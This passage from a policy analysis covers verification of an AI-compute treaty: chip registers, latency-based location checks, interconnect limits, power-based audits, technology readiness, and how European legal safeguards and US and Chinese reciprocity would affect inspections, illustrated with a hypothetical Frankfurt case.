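A chip register might have exposed the Frankfurt site before the run began. The register would give every AI chip a number and record its owner and location from the factory to the scrapyard. The agency could have seen that the declaration was out of date as soon as the 6,000 chips reached the building. Registering new chips is feasible because, as Ansari notes, fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies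 that own them. They expect researchers could trace much of the rest, but around a million chips would still be untraced, enough for 100 clusters like the one in Frankfurt.

A trusted server can check the chip locations listed in the register by sending each chip a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this check as not invasive. It also proposes asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which it rates as relatively invasive.

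Network monitoring can show something about what the chips are doing. The mildest version limits the data that can flow between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow outside link, which would carry enough data to answer customers' questions but too little for efficient training across groups. The Frankfurt site would need 79 such groups. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, these limits rely only on the amount and speed of the traffic, whereas taps usually collect its content. Ansari warns that the limits may not work for long, because start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

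Inspectors could also re-run a sample of the company's declared work on a secure cluster and compare the results. Power readings would then show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. The 4,000 declared chips could perform at most 96,000 chip-hours of work a day, but the electricity use implies about 240,000. Over ten days, the unexplained difference would be enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the threshold. The agency could establish this without entering the site, but it could not tell whether the extra chips were training a model or serving customers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a company might fake results it never computed, so re-running needs further tests to catch this.

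At declared sites, cameras, power sensors and network taps could operate all year, and inspectors would visit only when the readings did not match the declaration. AMC Insights (2026) proposes that an inspectorate rely mainly on a global monitoring network based on electricity data, chip exports and voluntary reports, and secondarily on site visits. The network would work worst against hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. The four it missed were all below that size. If the Frankfurt company had divided its chips between two seven-megawatt buildings, satellites might well have missed both.

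### What is ready now

The verification studies of 2025 and 2026 broadly agree on which methods governments can use today but differ on how soon the others will be usable.

| Method | Readiness | Visits it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections, interviews, whistleblower programmes, basic power data | Available now | None, though power data can show where to go |
| Chip registers and remote location checks | Ansari expects engineering work but no new research | Many visits to count chips |
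| Network taps | Developers have built prototypes, but the analysis and security need work | Some searches of logs at declared sites |
| Re-running large training jobs | Needs research and a cluster that both sides trust | Some visits to check declared runs |
| Meters built into chips | 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread | Most routine visits |

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya and colleagues are more optimistic about individual components and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) also favours equipment that operators can quickly add to existing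 data centres. However, a demonstration on a few servers would be little evidence of whether a government could defeat the equipment in a building it controls. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around most technical methods until developers have made substantial progress.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, thinks this gap means that a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

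The timing is awkward for a European drafter because the methods that could best replace entry are the least mature. The agency would therefore depend most on physical inspections in its first years, when courts and governments trusted it least. Scher and Thiergart make the same point more hopefully, saying that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The treaty could reduce routine visits to a site once the agency has approved the monitoring equipment there.

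### Rights and remote monitoring

Remote monitoring avoids the intrusion of a visit, but it can affect many more people. A data centre's electricity use reveals almost nothing about an individual customer, whereas a network tap could capture millions of private conversations with a chatbot. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and suggests running automatic classifiers on all users' prompts and all model outputs to detect banned research.

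The EU's Court of Justice would probably object to scanning on that scale unless the treaty limited it strictly. In 2014 it annulled an EU directive that required telecoms companies to store customers' connection data for six months to two years. The directive did not cover the content of messages, which a network tap might store. A drafter could address the fear of foreign spying by having the operator keep the content and show inspectors only hashes, but the operator would still store customers' conversations for a long time in case somebody wanted to check them.

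The treaty should therefore begin with the least revealing data. It could use power readings and traffic volumes everywhere, and allow content storage only for large training jobs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check, and that they withhold model weights and customer data. Lawfare describes software that could prove such claims without revealing the underlying data.

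As with the security cameras discussed earlier, a warrant for one visit cannot cover equipment that records continuously. A statute would have to authorise the equipment, and a court could review its use every year.

Remote shutdown raises the most serious constitutional question. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence, like the shared digital keys described earlier, would let the agency halt a company's work without a German decision. A court would very likely treat that as a transfer of sovereign powers. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown, as Baker and colleagues suggest for enforcement, would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would not give Germany the final decision unless its approval were required.

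### When every party claims the same safeguards

A treaty clause written to satisfy the French Constitutional Council would also apply in Texas and Inner Mongolia. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China about 15%. European safeguards would therefore have most of their effect outside Europe.

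The United States would demand some of them anyway. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that a site's owner opposed, and it barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. The implementing law also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The current US government prefers private checks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that American AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Washington might argue that these auditors make foreign inspectors unnecessary. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) rejects a similar argument, saying that companies' own reports do not replace external oversight.

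In China, a right to refuse inspections that violate "a fundamental principle of national law" could let the government withhold almost anything that Chinese law treats as a state secret. A warrant requirement is also weaker where the ruling party controls the courts, because the government could block an inspection by having a judge refuse the warrant, then present the refusal as an independent decision.

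We can make a simple estimate of how much this could matter by assuming that suspected runs resemble the one in Frankfurt and are spread across countries in proportion to their computing power, with 90% in the United States and China.

| Who uses the safeguards | Average chance that a run finishes before the halt |
|---|---|
| Only Europe and other smaller hosts, with repairs | 0.9% |
| Every party, with repairs | 2.8% |
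| Every party, but the United States and China ignore the repairs | 30% |

The first row depends on the two largest powers accepting direct access, which is very unlikely. The realistic choice is between the other two, where the repairs matter far more than the safeguards. The estimate also leaves out undetected runs and governments that refuse every inspection, so the real figures would be worse in all three rows.

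The treaty could make each safeguard conditional on a measure that limits its misuse. A clause might read: "A party may require a judge's authorisation only if it has designated a court that is available at all hours and decides within six hours." A state without such a court would have to admit inspectors without a warrant or accept an adverse inference. European governments could meet this condition with moderate changes to their laws, and it would make the safeguard harder for other states to exploit. The condition cannot make a court independent of its government, so an independent panel should examine any party whose judges repeatedly refuse warrants.

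Reciprocity also has advantages. An American company could challenge a stop order before the agency's tribunal, and a Chinese company could claim compensation for leaked secrets. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) hope that verification methods both countries trust can let them cooperate more. Protections that reassure a European court might also reassure a government that fears industrial espionage. If they brought the United States and China into the treaty, the benefit would far outweigh the hours lost in each inspection.

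The table below compares the five safeguards. Its inspection and halt times come from the Frankfurt case, with direct agency access as the baseline.

| Safeguard | Legal risk removed | Verification lost | Time added | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerated powers | High in Germany and Denmark, where courts reject open-ended mandates | Sites and methods missing from the list | None for a listed power; 18 months or more to add a new one | Broadly worded powers and an adjustable threshold |
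| National execution, including warrants | High in France and Norway; also helps in Germany and Ireland | Surprise, and some evidence if officials warn the operator | 118 hours before entry without repairs, 22 with them | Advance warrants with firm deadlines, and records stored off site |
| Parliamentary approval | High in Germany and France when the mandate grows | Coverage of new training methods until parliaments vote | None for an inspection; 90 days to 18 months or more for a change | Threshold reductions that parliament approves in advance |
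| Remedies | High under German law and the European Convention | Some detection methods that the agency must reveal in court | About 22 days before a halt if an appeal suspends the order; none if the order stays in force | An interim ruling within 72 hours |
| Withdrawal | High in France, moderate in Germany | All inspections once a state has left | None while the state is a party | Twelve months' notice and a freeze on new computing capacity |
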